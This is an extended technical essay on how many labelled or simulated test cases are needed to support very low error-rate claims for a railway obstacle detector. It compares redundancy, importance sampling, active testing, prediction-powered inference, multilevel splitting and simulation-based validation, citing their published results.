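Littlewood and Strigini argue in their 2011 review that evidence of good development practice supports a claim of perfection more directly than a claim of one failure in 10,000, because careful specification, code review and formal proof are all meant to leave no bugs.

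For a camera detector, though, the starting probability that it is perfect is zero, and no number of successes can raise it. Its developers expect errors, and a reported confidence of 99.99 percent implies one error in every 10,000 outputs. The approach may suit the simple programs around the detector, such as the logic that applies the brakes when the detector reports an obstacle.

Conservative inference from a single belief doesn't require perfection, so it can apply to a classifier, but the team will have trouble justifying the belief. In the exchange with Jones, Strigini draws on later work with his colleagues on self-driving cars. He concludes that strong claims remain hard to prove, and that confidence after safe operation depends heavily on confidence before it. A railway with a new kind of detector has little evidence to support that earlier confidence.

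### Two channels in the same fog

A railway can add a second detector and have the train brake if either one reports an obstacle. If each detector misses one obstacle in 1,000 and the misses are independent, both miss the same obstacle with probability 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. Testing each detector at one in 1,000 takes 2,995 obstacles with no errors, while testing the pair directly at one in a million would take about 3 million. Using the smaller tests to support the one-in-a-million figure relies on the assumption that the misses are independent.

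The assumption is usually too optimistic, because some inputs are hard for every channel. Suppose 1 percent of obstacles are hard to see. Each channel misses 10 percent of the hard ones and none of the others, so it misses 0.001 of all obstacles. Both channels miss

0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001

of all obstacles, which is 100 times the figure for independent channels. This happens even though the result of one channel on a particular obstacle has no influence on the other. Littlewood and Strigini give this as a reason why separately written programs tend to fail together: a failure in one suggests that the input was difficult, which makes a failure in the other more likely.

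If the team knows nothing about how the two channels' misses are related, it can claim only that the pair's miss rate is no worse than the better channel's, which is 0.001. The second channel then adds false alarms without strengthening the claim.

Knight and Leveson tested whether different versions of a program fail independently, in an experiment that Butler and Finelli summarise. They ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed on 0.07 percent of inputs on average, but they failed together far more often than independent programs would. Knight and Leveson therefore rejected independence at the 99 percent level.

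Butler and Finelli show how much depends on whether versions fail independently. Suppose three versions vote on each answer, and each is wrong on one input in a million. If they fail independently, two or more are wrong together on about 3 × 10^-12 of inputs, which is almost exactly the limit for the train. At one input a second, the system then fails with a probability of about 10^-8 in an hour. If we don't assume independence, that probability could be anywhere from zero to about 1 percent.

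Experiments can't confirm independence at such low rates, though they can refute it. In another of their examples, each version fails once in 100,000 hours, so independent versions would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If the versions actually failed together once in 10 million hours, a 100-year test would most likely show no joint failure, and the engineers might conclude that the versions were independent.

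A camera and a radar are more likely to fail independently than two networks that learned from the same images, since fog affects a radar much less than a camera. But both may miss a small object close to the ground, and one faulty power supply could disable both. The team would have to look for such shared causes and test them specifically.

Gleirscher and colleagues use three redundant modules in their freight-train design, each with two channels, and a voter combines the modules' results. In their analysis, the hazard rate is acceptable for some applications, but this result depends on the assumption that the modules are independent.

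### Asking less of the detector

Another way to meet an hourly limit is to make the system rely less on the detector. If a fence reduced obstacles from one every 1,000 hours to one every 10,000, the train detector could miss one obstacle in 1,000 instead of one in 10,000 and still meet the limit. An error-free test would then take 2,995 approaches instead of 29,956. Driving slowly enough to stop for an obstacle detected at short range would also help, because nearby obstacles are easier to see.

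Bishop and colleagues explain that the assessors of Sizewell B could accept a failure probability of 10^-3 instead of 10^-4 for its protection software partly because the plant also had a simpler protection system without software, which could support a stronger claim. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) report that British nuclear guidance at the time barred assessors from assuming a failure probability below 10^-4 for safety-critical software.

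Developers who follow a safety standard still need to work out such numbers. IEC 61508 calls for more evidence at higher integrity levels but, as Bishop and colleagues point out, does not explain how much evidence supports a particular confidence. The counts in its Annex D are the exception. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini found it "astonishing" that users of the standard still could not agree on what failure rate its recommended practices achieve.

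Guidance for machine learning has appeared since then. ISO/IEC TR 5469, on AI in safety functions, is a technical report, a type of ISO document that contains no requirements, so it doesn't set a mandatory number of test examples. Under ISO/PAS 8800, for road vehicles, developers are expected to build a safety argument for the AI system and manage its data sets as part of that argument. The European aviation regulator, EASA, asks applicants for quantified bounds on how well a model generalises to new data. For the train, the team would still have to derive its own number from the hazard limit, the expected number of obstacles and the dependence between channels.

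## Can choosing which examples to label reduce the number?

A railway whose trains already carry cameras can record millions of images cheaply and run its detector on all of them, but labelling them costs money. If the railway labels a random sample, nearly all the labels go to outputs that turn out to be right, so it would rather label outputs that are likely to be wrong. The error rate among those outputs would overestimate the overall error rate, so the railway has to correct for how it chose them.

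### Weighting the examples back

*Importance sampling* makes this correction with weights. If the team labels images in fog ten times as often as they occur in use, it counts each error in fog as a tenth of an error. In general, let u(x) be the probability of image x in use and t(x) its probability in the test. Each labelled output gets the weight u(x)/t(x), and the estimate from n outputs is

estimate = (1/n) × sum of the weights of the wrong outputs.

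On average this equals the error rate p. The team draws image x with probability t(x), which cancels the t(x) in its weight, so each wrong output contributes u(x), and these contributions add up to p. The only condition is that t(x) is above zero for every image that the detector gets wrong. The variance of the estimate is

(1/n) × [sum of u(x)²/t(x) over all wrong outputs − p²].

In plain random sampling, t(x) equals u(x), and the formula becomes p(1 − p)/n. For the standard error to be 10 percent of p, n must be about 100/p, which is a million labels at an error rate of 0.0001.

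The variance falls if the test draws wrong outputs more often than they occur in use. Ideally it would draw only wrong outputs, each in proportion to u(x). Every weight would then equal p, the variance would be zero, and a single label would give the exact error rate. Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Active Testing*, confirmed this by giving their program the true answers before it sampled. In practice a team doesn't know which outputs are wrong and has to guess, usually with the help of a second model. How many labels this saves depends on how accurate the guesses are. *Low-Shot Validation* (2021), which estimates how well classifiers recognise rare categories, makes the same point that importance sampling is efficient only if the team knows accurately how likely each item is to belong to the category.

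### A second model that finds nine errors in ten

Suppose the train detector has an error rate of 0.0001 in its top group. A second model, trained differently, flags 1 percent of the group's outputs as doubtful, and these contain 90 percent of the errors. The team can draw a fixed number of outputs from each part, which statisticians call stratified sampling, and add up the results:

estimate = 0.01 × share wrong among the flagged + 0.99 × share wrong among the unflagged.

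The variance is smallest when the number of labels in each part is proportional to the part's share of all outputs times √(p(1 − p)), the standard deviation of a single outcome there, where p is the part's error rate. This rule, called Neyman allocation, gives the following numbers for a standard error of 10 percent.

| | Flagged | Unflagged |
|---|---|---|
| Share of outputs | 1 percent | 99 percent |
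| Error rate | 0.009 | 0.0000101 |
| Labels | 38,600 | 128,700 |
| Expected errors | 348 | 1.3 |

The total is about 167,000 labels instead of a million, a sixfold reduction. A better second model, one that flagged 99 percent of the errors, would make the reduction about 25-fold.

The team also needs many more images than labels. To find 38,600 flagged outputs, it has to run both models on about 3.9 million outputs in the top group. If each train keeps one image a minute and runs 5,000 hours a year, a fleet of 100 trains takes about seven weeks to record that many, or longer if many images fall outside the group.

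The saving comes almost entirely from labelling a larger fraction of the flagged part than of the rest. If the team divided its labels in proportion to the parts' sizes, with 1 percent going to flagged outputs, the variance would fall by only 0.8 percent. But Neyman allocation depends on the error rates in both parts, which the team doesn't know before labelling. In *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026) consider it generally infeasible for this reason, so they divide labels in proportion to size and use importance sampling within each part.

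### The unflagged outputs still need their labels

The sixfold saving in labels applies to estimating the error rate. A safety argument has to show that the error rate is at most some limit. The second model helps much less with that, because nobody has shown that it flags 90 percent of the errors.

Suppose the team allots half of the 0.0001 limit to each part. Showing at 95 percent statistical confidence that the unflagged outputs have an error rate below 0.00005 takes 59,914 labelled outputs without an error, twice the 29,956 that a plain test of the whole group needs. Other ways of dividing the limit can't get the total below the plain test either, because all of the detector's errors might be among the unflagged outputs. Ruling out an error rate of 0.0001/0.99 there takes about 29,660 labelled outputs without an error, and the flagged outputs need the remaining 300.

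The number drops only if the team assumes that the unflagged outputs are safe. The team then has to show only that the flagged 1 percent has an error rate of at most 0.01, which takes 299 labelled outputs without an error. But the safety claim then depends on an untested assumption about the other 99 percent of outputs.

The flags can still help a good detector pass. If its error rate is half the limit, a plain test with a 90 percent chance of passing takes about 255,000 labels. With the same second model, the team can instead test about 25,000 flagged outputs, allowing 129 errors, and about 156,000 unflagged outputs, allowing two. Because the detector must pass both tests, each can use the full 5 percent significance level. The detector has about a 90 percent chance of passing both, and together they take 181,000 labels, 29 percent fewer than the plain test.

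### Precise and wrong

In the two-part example, the team expects 348 errors among the flagged outputs but only 1.3 among the others. About 27 percent of the time, it finds none among the others. In that case it estimates the error rate at about 0.00009 and, using the textbook formula, reports a 95 percent interval from about 0.000081 to 0.000099, which excludes the true value of 0.0001. The interval is too narrow because the formula again treats an observed zero as certain.

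Importance sampling can fail more badly if the second model has a blind spot. Suppose half of the detector's errors involve a kind of obstacle that the second model also takes for clear track, and the test draws such images at a hundredth of their rate in use. With 100,000 labels, the expected number of these errors in the test is

100,000 × 0.00005 / 100 = 0.05.

In about 95 percent of tests, none of these images is drawn. The estimate is then near 0.00005, half the true rate, and its standard error may be small because the test finds many of the other errors. In the remaining 5 percent, usually one is drawn. It has a weight of 100, so it adds 100/100,000 = 0.001 to the estimate, ten times the claimed limit. The estimate is right on average, but almost every test gives a wrong answer. If the test can never draw such images, the estimate is wrong even on average, and the data would not be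 enough to detect the error.

Kossen and colleagues guard against extreme weights by giving every example a minimum chance of selection. The railway can do this by drawing half of its labels at random from the whole group and half from the flagged outputs. No weight can then exceed 2, so even with a useless second model the team needs at most about twice as many labels as in plain sampling. With the second model from the example, the variance still falls 4.6-fold. If the random half contains at least 29,956 outputs, it also serves as an ordinary error-free test, which doesn't depend on the second model.

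### How much active testing has saved

Kossen and colleagues call this procedure *active testing*. A separate model, called a *surrogate*, predicts the right answers and guides the choice of examples to label. The team can retrain it as labels come in. Their estimator is a form of importance sampling, adjusted for the fact that no example is labelled twice. The method needed about a quarter as many labels as random sampling to reach the same precision on two sets of small images, and closer to half as many on CIFAR-100, which has more classes.

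A detector's own confidence is a poor guide to its errors. In one experiment, with a network that had learned from only 250 pictures of clothes, choosing examples by the network's uncertainty was worse than choosing at random. On CIFAR-100, a network's scores underestimated the loss on some confident mistakes by orders of magnitude, while a group of separately trained networks caught most of them. This matters especially for a 99.99 percent claim, because every output the claim covers already has a score close to 1. The surrogate used to choose examples must make different mistakes from the detector, but it needn't be more accurate. For the pictures of clothes, the best surrogate was a random forest, a much simpler model.

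*Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (Berrada, Kossen and colleagues, 2025) reduced the method's computation enough to make it practical for language models. The surrogate is a language model that is given a few labelled examples in its prompt and then stays fixed, and it can be ten times smaller than the model under test. Across four text-classification tasks, the method lowered the squared estimation error by 32 percent on average. This error is inversely proportional to the number of labels, so the same accuracy would take roughly a third fewer labels.

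Berrada and colleagues got their worst result when a large model served as the surrogate for a model of the same size on sentences from film reviews. Active testing failed there because of wrong labels. Of the 45 examples on which the tested model did worst, 75 percent were mislabelled, and the method worked again once the examples with the highest losses were removed. This probably happened because both models gave the same right answer to the mislabelled sentences, so the test seldom drew them. When it did draw one, the right answer would have counted as a serious error with a large weight. A few wrong labels could likewise dominate the estimate for a train detector that makes few real errors.

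A team that runs active testing once also needs to know how far off its estimate might be. Berrada and colleagues estimate this by resampling the weighted losses. Their approximate 95 percent intervals for the estimation error contained the true value 88 percent of the time, and the method has no theoretical guarantee. That may be good enough for monitoring a language model, but a safety claim needs intervals that contain the true value at least as often as stated.

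In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried two versions of the weighted estimator on models that write out their answers, and neither beat random sampling. They attribute this to the weights, which magnify any mismatch between the questions that are hard for the surrogate and those that are hard for the model under test. They dropped the weights and instead had a smaller model answer each question ten times, grouped the questions by how much its answers differed in meaning, and approximated Neyman allocation across the groups. This saved 15 to 28 percent of the labels on four benchmarks, and 22.9 percent on average.

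Better allocation would hardly have raised that figure. On one benchmark, the squared error of their method was 83.7 percent of that of random sampling, and an ideal allocation based on the true variances would have lowered it only to 82.8 percent. A larger saving would need groups that separate right answers from wrong ones more sharply. An earlier paper, *Needle in a Haystack* (2020), describes stratified sampling as the less effective of the two methods. Liu and colleagues' results suggest that this depends on how well the surrogate predicts the errors, since poor predictions harm stratification less than they harm the other method.

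Marsigli and Lopez de Haro combine both methods and report results at lower error rates than the others. The table shows how many labels random sampling would need to match their squared error, as a multiple of the number they used. It uses the smallest sample size they list for each data set.

| Data set | Error rate | Labels | Times as many for random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit defaults | 18.88 percent | 500 | 1.4 |
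| CIFAR-10 (small images) | 18.83 percent | 200 | 1.7 |
| Digits | 3.78 percent | 40 | 2.5 |
| Breast cancer | 2.46 percent | 50 | 1.7 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.99 percent | 100 | 9.0 |
| Proprietary data | 0.44 percent | 500 | 6.3 |

The two largest savings were at the two lowest error rates, which is encouraging, but six data sets with different classifiers don't establish a trend. The gains also varied with the method. On the breast cancer data, importance sampling alone did slightly worse than random sampling.

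None of these active-testing studies reports a saving at an error rate below 0.001. The lowest rate in the table, 0.0044, is 44 times the train detector's limit. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) estimates probabilities between 10^-5 and 10^-9, but these are the probabilities that a language model will produce one particular output, and estimating them doesn't require people to label real inputs.

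### Predictions as a supplement to labels

A second model can also help after a plain random sample, without influencing which outputs the team labels. The method is called *prediction-powered inference*, and Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) introduced it in a paper of that name. For the train, let Y be 1 if the detector is wrong and 0 if it is right, and let f be the second model's guess at Y. The team computes

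estimate = average of f over N unlabelled outputs − average of (f − Y) over n labelled ones.

The average of the guesses f over the N unlabelled outputs needs no labels but may be biased. The average of f − Y over the n labelled examples, where Y is the true label, estimates that bias, and subtracting it corrects the first average. The variance of the result is about Var(f − Y)/n + Var(f)/N. With millions of unlabelled outputs the second term hardly matters, so the number of labels needed depends on how closely the guesses match the truth.

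When errors are rare, the second model's guesses have to be extremely accurate to reduce the number of labels needed. If f is 1 for the 1 percent of outputs that the second model flags, and only 9 in 1,000 flagged outputs are errors, then f is wrong about nearly all the flagged outputs. The variance of f − Y is then about 0.0098, compared with 0.0001 for Y alone, so the team would need almost 100 times as many labels as it would without the second model.

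*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a later version that multiplies the predictions by a constant. The estimate is still right on average for any fixed constant, and a suitable constant keeps the variance no higher than with labels alone. In the example, the best constant is about 0.009 and saves 0.8 percent of the labels, the same saving as from a stratified sample divided in proportion to the size of each stratum.

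When errors are rare and unlabelled outputs plentiful, the share of labels saved is roughly

share of errors that the second model flags × share of its flags that are errors.

A model that flags 90 percent of the errors therefore halves the labelling only if at least 56 percent of its flags are real errors, which means it can flag at most about 1.6 outputs in every 10,000. A team with such a model would probably do better to build it into the detector.

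The usual intervals for this method rely on the central limit theorem, so they can be far too narrow when errors are rare. Angelopoulos and colleagues also give versions that hold at every sample size. *Prediction-Powered E-Values* (2025) extends the method to tests based on betting, in which the team may improve the second model and change how it collects data during the test. The team can therefore combine predictions with a deliberate choice of examples, but it still needs to check the outputs that the second model rates as safe.

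### Searches for confident mistakes

Some researchers want to find a classifier's confident mistakes rather than measure how often they occur. Bennette, Dufek and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Adversarial Distances to Efficiently Discover Classifier Errors*, start from the idea that a classifier may be overconfident about an input if a small change is enough to alter its answer. Their search has four steps:

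- Change each input a little at a time until the classifier gives a different answer, and record the size of the change.
- Fit a curve that shows how large a change the classifier's answers usually withstand at each level of confidence.
- Rank the inputs by how far they fall below the curve.
- Label the ones furthest below it first.

They measure success by dividing the number of errors found by the number expected from the reported confidences. They tested the search on three small data sets with deliberately skewed training examples, labelling 50 of 250 outputs above 65 percent confidence. On a set of speech sounds, it found about twice as many errors as expected. On a set of sentences where the classifier was already well calibrated, it found about as many as expected, and the competing searches found fewer.

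These ratios apply only to the outputs that the search selected. The search always takes the lowest-ranked inputs, so the others have no chance of selection, and no weight can correct for that. If the 50 most suspicious outputs contain twice as many errors as expected, the other 200 could still have a high error rate or no errors at all.

A search can still refute a claim with very few labels. Suppose a team draws 10,000 outputs at random from the 99.99 percent group without labelling them. If the detector is calibrated at that level, they should contain about one error. If a search finds six errors among its first 50 labels, the whole set contains at least six, which would happen with a calibrated detector only about once in 1,700 draws. This shows that the detector is overconfident, however the team chose the 50. Finding no errors would not be comparable evidence for the claim, because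 the remaining 9,950 outputs could contain any number of errors that the search can't detect.

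## Can simulation supply the missing failures?

A railway simulator can put a fallen branch on the track, thicken the fog and render the picture that a train's camera would take. Nobody has to label the picture, because the program placed the branch. The team can also make failures more likely by requesting small, distant obstacles at dusk instead of waiting for them.

If a scene takes one second to render and judge, one computer can process 29,956 scenes in about eight hours and a million in 12 days. Plain random sampling in a simulator is therefore practical at an error rate of 0.0001. But measuring a rate of 10^-7 with a standard error of 10 percent would take a billion scenes, or about 32 years of computing. For rates that low, or for slow simulators, the team needs a method that finds failures sooner.

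### Four stages of one in ten

*Multilevel splitting* replaces one rare event with a chain of common ones. Suppose the detector misses 1 in 10,000 simulated obstacles. The team needs a danger score for every scene, such as the detector's confidence that the track is clear. It then works in stages:

- Draw 3,600 obstacle scenes at random, run the detector on them and keep the 360 with the highest scores.
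- Copy these until there are 3,600 again. Change each copy in many small random steps, for instance to slightly thicker fog or a slightly smaller branch, and undo any step that takes the score below the lowest of the 360.
- Keep the top tenth of the new scenes, and copy and change them in the same way. Then do this once more.
- In the fourth set of 3,600, count the scenes in which the detector misses the obstacle. If it misses a tenth of them, the estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001.

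The program also accepts steps towards unusual scenes less often than steps towards common ones. After enough steps, the copies are spread over the dangerous scenes in the same proportions as the simulator would have produced them.

The squared relative error of a share q estimated from N runs is (1 − q)/(qN), which is 9/N for a share of one tenth. In the ideal case, the errors of the four stages are independent, so their squared relative errors add up to 36/N. A relative error of 10 percent means 36/N = 0.01, so each stage needs 3,600 runs, for a total of 14,400. Plain sampling needs a million runs for the same precision. With k stages the total is 900k², so estimating a rate of 10^-7 in seven stages takes 44,100 runs instead of a billion.

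These totals leave out the small steps, each of which takes another run of the detector. In *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) used 10,000 samples and moved each one 1,000 steps between stages, or 10 million runs per round. At a rate of 0.0001, the three rounds between four stages would take 30 million runs, far more than plain sampling. At 10^-8, seven rounds would take 70 million, while plain sampling needs 10 billion for a 10 percent error. Webb and colleagues found that with stages of one tenth, 100 steps did about as well as 1,000. Even so, splitting helps little at a rate of 0.0001, though it saves a great many runs at much lower rates.

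They tested splitting on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide, using 500 statements about the network's behaviour. Other researchers' exact methods showed that 172 of the statements had exceptions and the rest had none. Splitting found exceptions to all 172. Plain sampling, with ten billion samples per statement, missed the exceptions to 8 statements where they were among the rarest, and took about three minutes where splitting typically took three seconds. Where plain sampling found enough exceptions to measure their rate, the two methods agreed closely.

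The method also worked on an image network with about two million parameters. The inputs were made by randomly changing the pixels of a single picture, so the result applies to altered versions of that picture rather than to the pictures a camera would take.

Splitting finds failures by making small changes to near-failures. If the detector handles branches well even in fog but never recognises a grey plastic sheet, small changes to a foggy branch may never lead to the sheet. The estimate would then leave out the failures to recognise the sheet.

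### Steering the traffic towards a crash

A program can also learn where the failures are and then apply importance sampling with the weights described earlier. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) did this for a simulated self-driving car among five other cars on a 2-kilometre stretch of Californian motorway. About 500 numbers define each scenario, including the cars' positions and speeds and 404 weights of a neural network that imitates human drivers. A run counts as dangerous if the car comes within a set time of a collision.

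Their program uses the *cross-entropy method*. It draws 5,000 scenarios, picks the most dangerous 1 percent and shifts the probabilities so that similar scenarios come up more often. After 100 such rounds, it draws a fresh sample from the learned distribution and weights the results to match how often each scenario would occur in normal traffic. The table compares 100,000 weighted runs with 1.3 million plain ones, for four definitions of danger. The last column follows from the standard errors.

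| Dangerous runs per million, plain sampling | Weighted estimate | Plain runs that would be as precise |
|---|---|---|
| 12.4 ± 3.1 | 19.8 ± 8.9 | about 160,000 |
| 80.6 ± 7.9 | 66.1 ± 15 | about 360,000 |
| 1,330 ± 32 | 1,080 ± 95 | about 150,000 |
| 1,860 ± 38 | 1,640 ± 140 | about 95,000 |

O'Kelly and colleagues report that the variance fell by a factor of 2 to 16, depending on the definition of danger. The gain was smaller in three of these four cases. Learning the distribution took another 500,000 runs. The third weighted estimate is about 2.5 standard errors too low, which may be chance or may mean that the learned distribution underrepresents some kinds of danger.

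They then tested a car that steers by camera, using images rendered by the simulator, with only 20,000 runs used for learning. All four weighted estimates were lower than the plain ones, but with 50,000 runs on each side, the comparison is too imprecise to show whether the method caused the difference.

Importance sampling becomes harder with hundreds of variables. According to *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020), multilevel splitting works better than the cross-entropy method when there are many variables.

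Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, report far larger savings. They let most of the simulated traffic behave naturally, while a neural network decides when a nearby car should make a dangerous manoeuvre. To train such networks, they discard the moments when no crash is in prospect, more than 99 percent of all time steps in their main experiments. On a two-lane motorway, the trained system needed an average of 91,000 drives of 400 metres to measure the crash rate to within 30 percent, while plain simulation needed 190 million. For drives of 25 kilometres, the numbers were 1,800 and 1.7 million.

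Feng and colleagues checked the motorway result against 234 million plain simulated drives, and the crash rates agreed within the precision of the test. But at a rate of 1.58 × 10^-7 per drive, those drives contained only about 37 crashes, so an error of 20 percent could have gone unnoticed. The training method also matters, because the crash rate came out too low when they trained the network on traffic that it was itself steering.

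They then put a real car on two test tracks and simulated the traffic around it. Reaching the same precision took 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other, compared with more than 20 million for plain testing. Nobody can check this comparison by driving 20 million tests on a track. The scenarios also vary only the traffic and the road layout. Weather and light are likely to matter more for a camera looking for branches.

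### Too low, with no warning

Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, show how wrong these methods can be without any sign of it. They built a two-dimensional example with two separate regions of failure and a failure probability they could calculate accurately. Cross-entropy sampling from a single bell curve concentrated on one region and put the probability about 50 percent too low, while its reported relative error was mostly below 5 percent. Multilevel splitting gave an estimate 30 to 40 percent too low. Sampling from two bell curves worked well, but to choose two, a team would have to know that there are two kinds of failure.

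Their remedy is to calculate an upper bound instead of a best estimate. It assumes that failure is *monotone*, meaning that if a scenario causes a failure, any scenario at least as extreme in every respect does too. A first batch of runs identifies some safe scenarios, and everything milder than one of these must then be safe. The method counts all other scenarios as failures, including untested ones, and calculates how likely they are. A neural network simplifies the boundary between the safe scenarios and the rest to keep the calculation manageable.

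In their driving example, a car follows another whose driver accelerates and brakes at random. They estimate that 1,000 runs, or about 400 seconds of computing, can show whether the crash rate is below 10^-8, where plain sampling would take 3.7 months. But plain sampling produced no crashes, so they had no direct check on the bounds. The method also assumes that the random inputs follow a bell curve or a similar distribution.

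A train detector probably doesn't always make confident mistakes more often as fog thickens. Thicker fog makes it more likely to miss a branch, but may also lower its reported confidence, so that the wrong output drops out of the 99.99 percent group. Confident mistakes could be most common in medium fog, in which case a bound that assumes thicker fog is always worse would not be valid.

### 100,000 samples for 99.99 percent

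Some verification tools support a 99.99 percent statement by counting samples. VeriVITAL's *Probabilistic Verification Theory*, which documents a toolbox for neural networks, gives an example with 100,000 samples. The toolbox measures how far each output lies from a central value and uses the second-largest distance as its limit. This gives a statistical confidence of more than 99.95 percent that over 99.99 percent of new samples will stay within that limit.

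This is the earlier test with one allowed error. At an error rate of 0.0001, the team would expect 10 errors in 100,000 samples, and the chance of at most one is e^(−10) × 11, or 0.0005. The samples are random variations of one input, drawn from a distribution the user chooses, and the count restarts for each new input. So the 99.99 percent describes how stable the outputs are around one picture, not how often the network is right on pictures from a railway line.

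The number of samples required can depend heavily on the formula. *SAVER* (Sivaramakrishnan, Pilipovsky and colleagues, 2024) is a toolbox that offers two methods. For a 99.9 percent statement at 99.9 percent statistical confidence, one requires 12,510 samples and the other 3,800,452. The second needs more samples because it estimates the whole distribution of results to within 0.001, although the statement concerns a single point on it. The formula for a test with no errors gives 6,905. The samples for either method can come from a simulator, but neither calculation checks whether the simulator is realistic.

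### Continuing the pattern of near misses

A team that has seen no failures can still measure how close each test came to failing, and extrapolate from those distances to estimate the failure rate. The estimate depends heavily on the distribution the distances are assumed to follow. Suppose the detector passes all of 100 obstacle scenes, and the average distance from a miss is 3.72 standard deviations. The miss rate is 0.0001 if the distances follow a normal distribution, but 0.001 if they follow one with slightly heavier tails (Student's t with 10 degrees of freedom). A hundred scenes would often be too few to tell the two distributions apart.

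*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) encountered this problem with language models. Some queries are more likely than others to produce a harmful answer, and the paper forecasts what share of queries will exceed a given probability of doing so when none did in the evaluation. A forecast based on extreme value theory worked well in all the paper's settings. A log-normal curve moderately underestimated the extreme values and therefore drastically underestimated how often they occur.

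Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared extrapolation with importance sampling on problems with known answers. They asked how often random input leads a small language model to output one particular token (a word or part of a word). They measured the true rates, between 10^-9 and 10^-5, using about 4.3 billion random inputs for each model and type of input. They then limited each method to 65,536 runs, in which plain sampling would almost never produce the token.

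The main extrapolation method splits the model's internal state for each input into two parts, then combines parts from different inputs as if they were independent. This turns 65,536 real states into 4.3 billion artificial ones, enough for some to produce the rare token. Importance sampling, which has to find real inputs that produce the token, did better overall, and both methods did better than plain sampling.

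But Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a team wouldn't have in practice. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* compares the methods without that adjustment. Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens, and the recombined states gave estimates that were too high, especially for those tokens. The paper's own method applies multilevel splitting to the internal states. Its estimates centred more closely on the true values but varied more, and some were far too low because the states had heavier tails than the fitted distribution. For a safety claim, recombining states may be the better choice because it overestimates the risk. Even the true rates are uncertain for the rarest tokens, since 4.3 billion inputs contain only about four cases of an event with a rate of 10^-9.

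The paper also describes a method, published by Angell and others in 2026, for estimating how often a model gives a harmful answer to a fixed query. The method alters the model's internal states to make such answers common, then weights the results to recover the original model's rate. This can take far fewer samples than plain sampling, but it doesn't measure how often users will send such queries.

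For the train detector, extrapolation assumes that the rare misses are more extreme versions of the near misses. A team that measures how the detector's scores fall as branches get smaller can make a reasonable guess about very small branches, but it can't learn anything about plastic sheets this way.

### Wrong about one scene in 10,000

A simulated failure rate applies only to the scenes the simulator produces. O'Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that theirs is meaningful only as far as data can show how traffic really behaves. For a camera-based detector, the simulated images must also be accurate. If 1 in 5,000 real obstacles is a plastic sheet that nobody thought to simulate, and the detector misses every one, the real miss rate is at least 0.0002 even if the simulation shows no misses.

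Checking a simulated failure rate of 0.0001 against the real rate requires the real failures that the simulation was meant to replace. Agreement on more common events is weaker evidence, because a simulator that reproduces how often the detector misses branches at 600 metres may still be wrong about branches at 200 metres.

The team could rebuild real scenes in the simulator and run the detector on both versions. They could then correct the simulated failure rate as in prediction-powered inference, with the simulator as the second model. For each pair, let R be 1 if the detector fails on the real scene and 0 otherwise, and define S the same way for the simulated scene. The team adds the average of R − S to the simulated failure rate.

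If every kind of scene is as common in the simulator as on the line, the team can estimate the simulated failure rate from as many runs as it likes, but correcting that rate to match reality requires real, labelled scenes. Suppose the simulated rate is 0.00005 and the limit is 0.0001. The team must then show that real failures without a simulated counterpart occur in at most 0.00005 of scenes. That takes 59,914 pairs of real and simulated scenes with no such failure, whereas a plain test on real scenes takes only 29,956 scenes with no failure at all.

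Pairs can save labels when the aim is to estimate the rate. If the detector tends to fail on the same scenes in both versions, R − S varies less than R alone, and statisticians call S a *control variate*. If the simulation reproduces 80 percent of the real failures, and 80 percent of its failures also happen in reality, the team saves about 0.8 × 0.8, or 64 percent, of the labels. Estimating a rate of 0.0001 with a standard error of 10 percent then takes about 360,000 real scenes instead of a million. The team would still need many real failures to establish those two percentages.

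A bound on the gap between real and simulated pictures would avoid the need for failures. The two failure rates can't differ by more than the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two sources give to any set of pictures. But this distance would have to be tiny. If a program can correctly label 60 percent of an even mix of photographs and renderings, the distance is at least 0.2, which is 2,000 times the limit of 0.0001. Modern image classifiers could probably do much better.

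A more promising approach is to bound how much the detector's danger score changes when a rendering is replaced with the matching photograph. If the change never exceeds h, the team can count every simulated scene within h of a failure as a failure. The resulting rate is an upper bound on the real rate, again if the mix of scenes is right. But testing pairs of renderings and photographs can show only that larger changes are rare. If the change stays within h in all 3,000 pairs tested, it may still exceed h in up to 0.1 percent of scenes, which is ten times the limit.

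A simulator is much more convincing as a source of counterexamples. O'Kelly and colleagues point out that their search still finds dangerous scenarios when the traffic model is inaccurate. A railway can stage a simulated failure on a real track, and if the detector misses the obstacle there too, the failure is real even if the simulator is inaccurate. Simulated failures can also help in choosing which real images to label first.

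### Simulated obstacles and reported confidence

The driving studies count crashes and near-crashes, Webb and colleagues count exceptions to a stated property, and Wu and Hilton count particular outputs. None of them compares the error rate in a confidence group with the model's reported confidence.

For the train detector, a team could make that comparison by combining a simulator with real data. A confident "track clear" report is wrong only if there is an obstacle, so the error rate of the group is

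share of images with an obstacle × q / share of images in the group,

where q is the chance that the detector reports "track clear" at 99.99 percent or above when an obstacle is present. The team can find the share of images in the group by running the detector on unlabelled images from the line. Inspection records may give an upper limit on how many images contain obstacles. Only q has to come from the simulator.

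Suppose one image in 1,000 contains an obstacle and 60 percent of images are in the group. The error rate is then at most 0.0001 as long as q is no higher than 0.06. If q is 0.0006 in simulation, the real q could be 100 times higher and the claim would still be true. Obstacles missing from the simulation, such as plastic sheets, would matter only if they made up several percent of all real obstacles.

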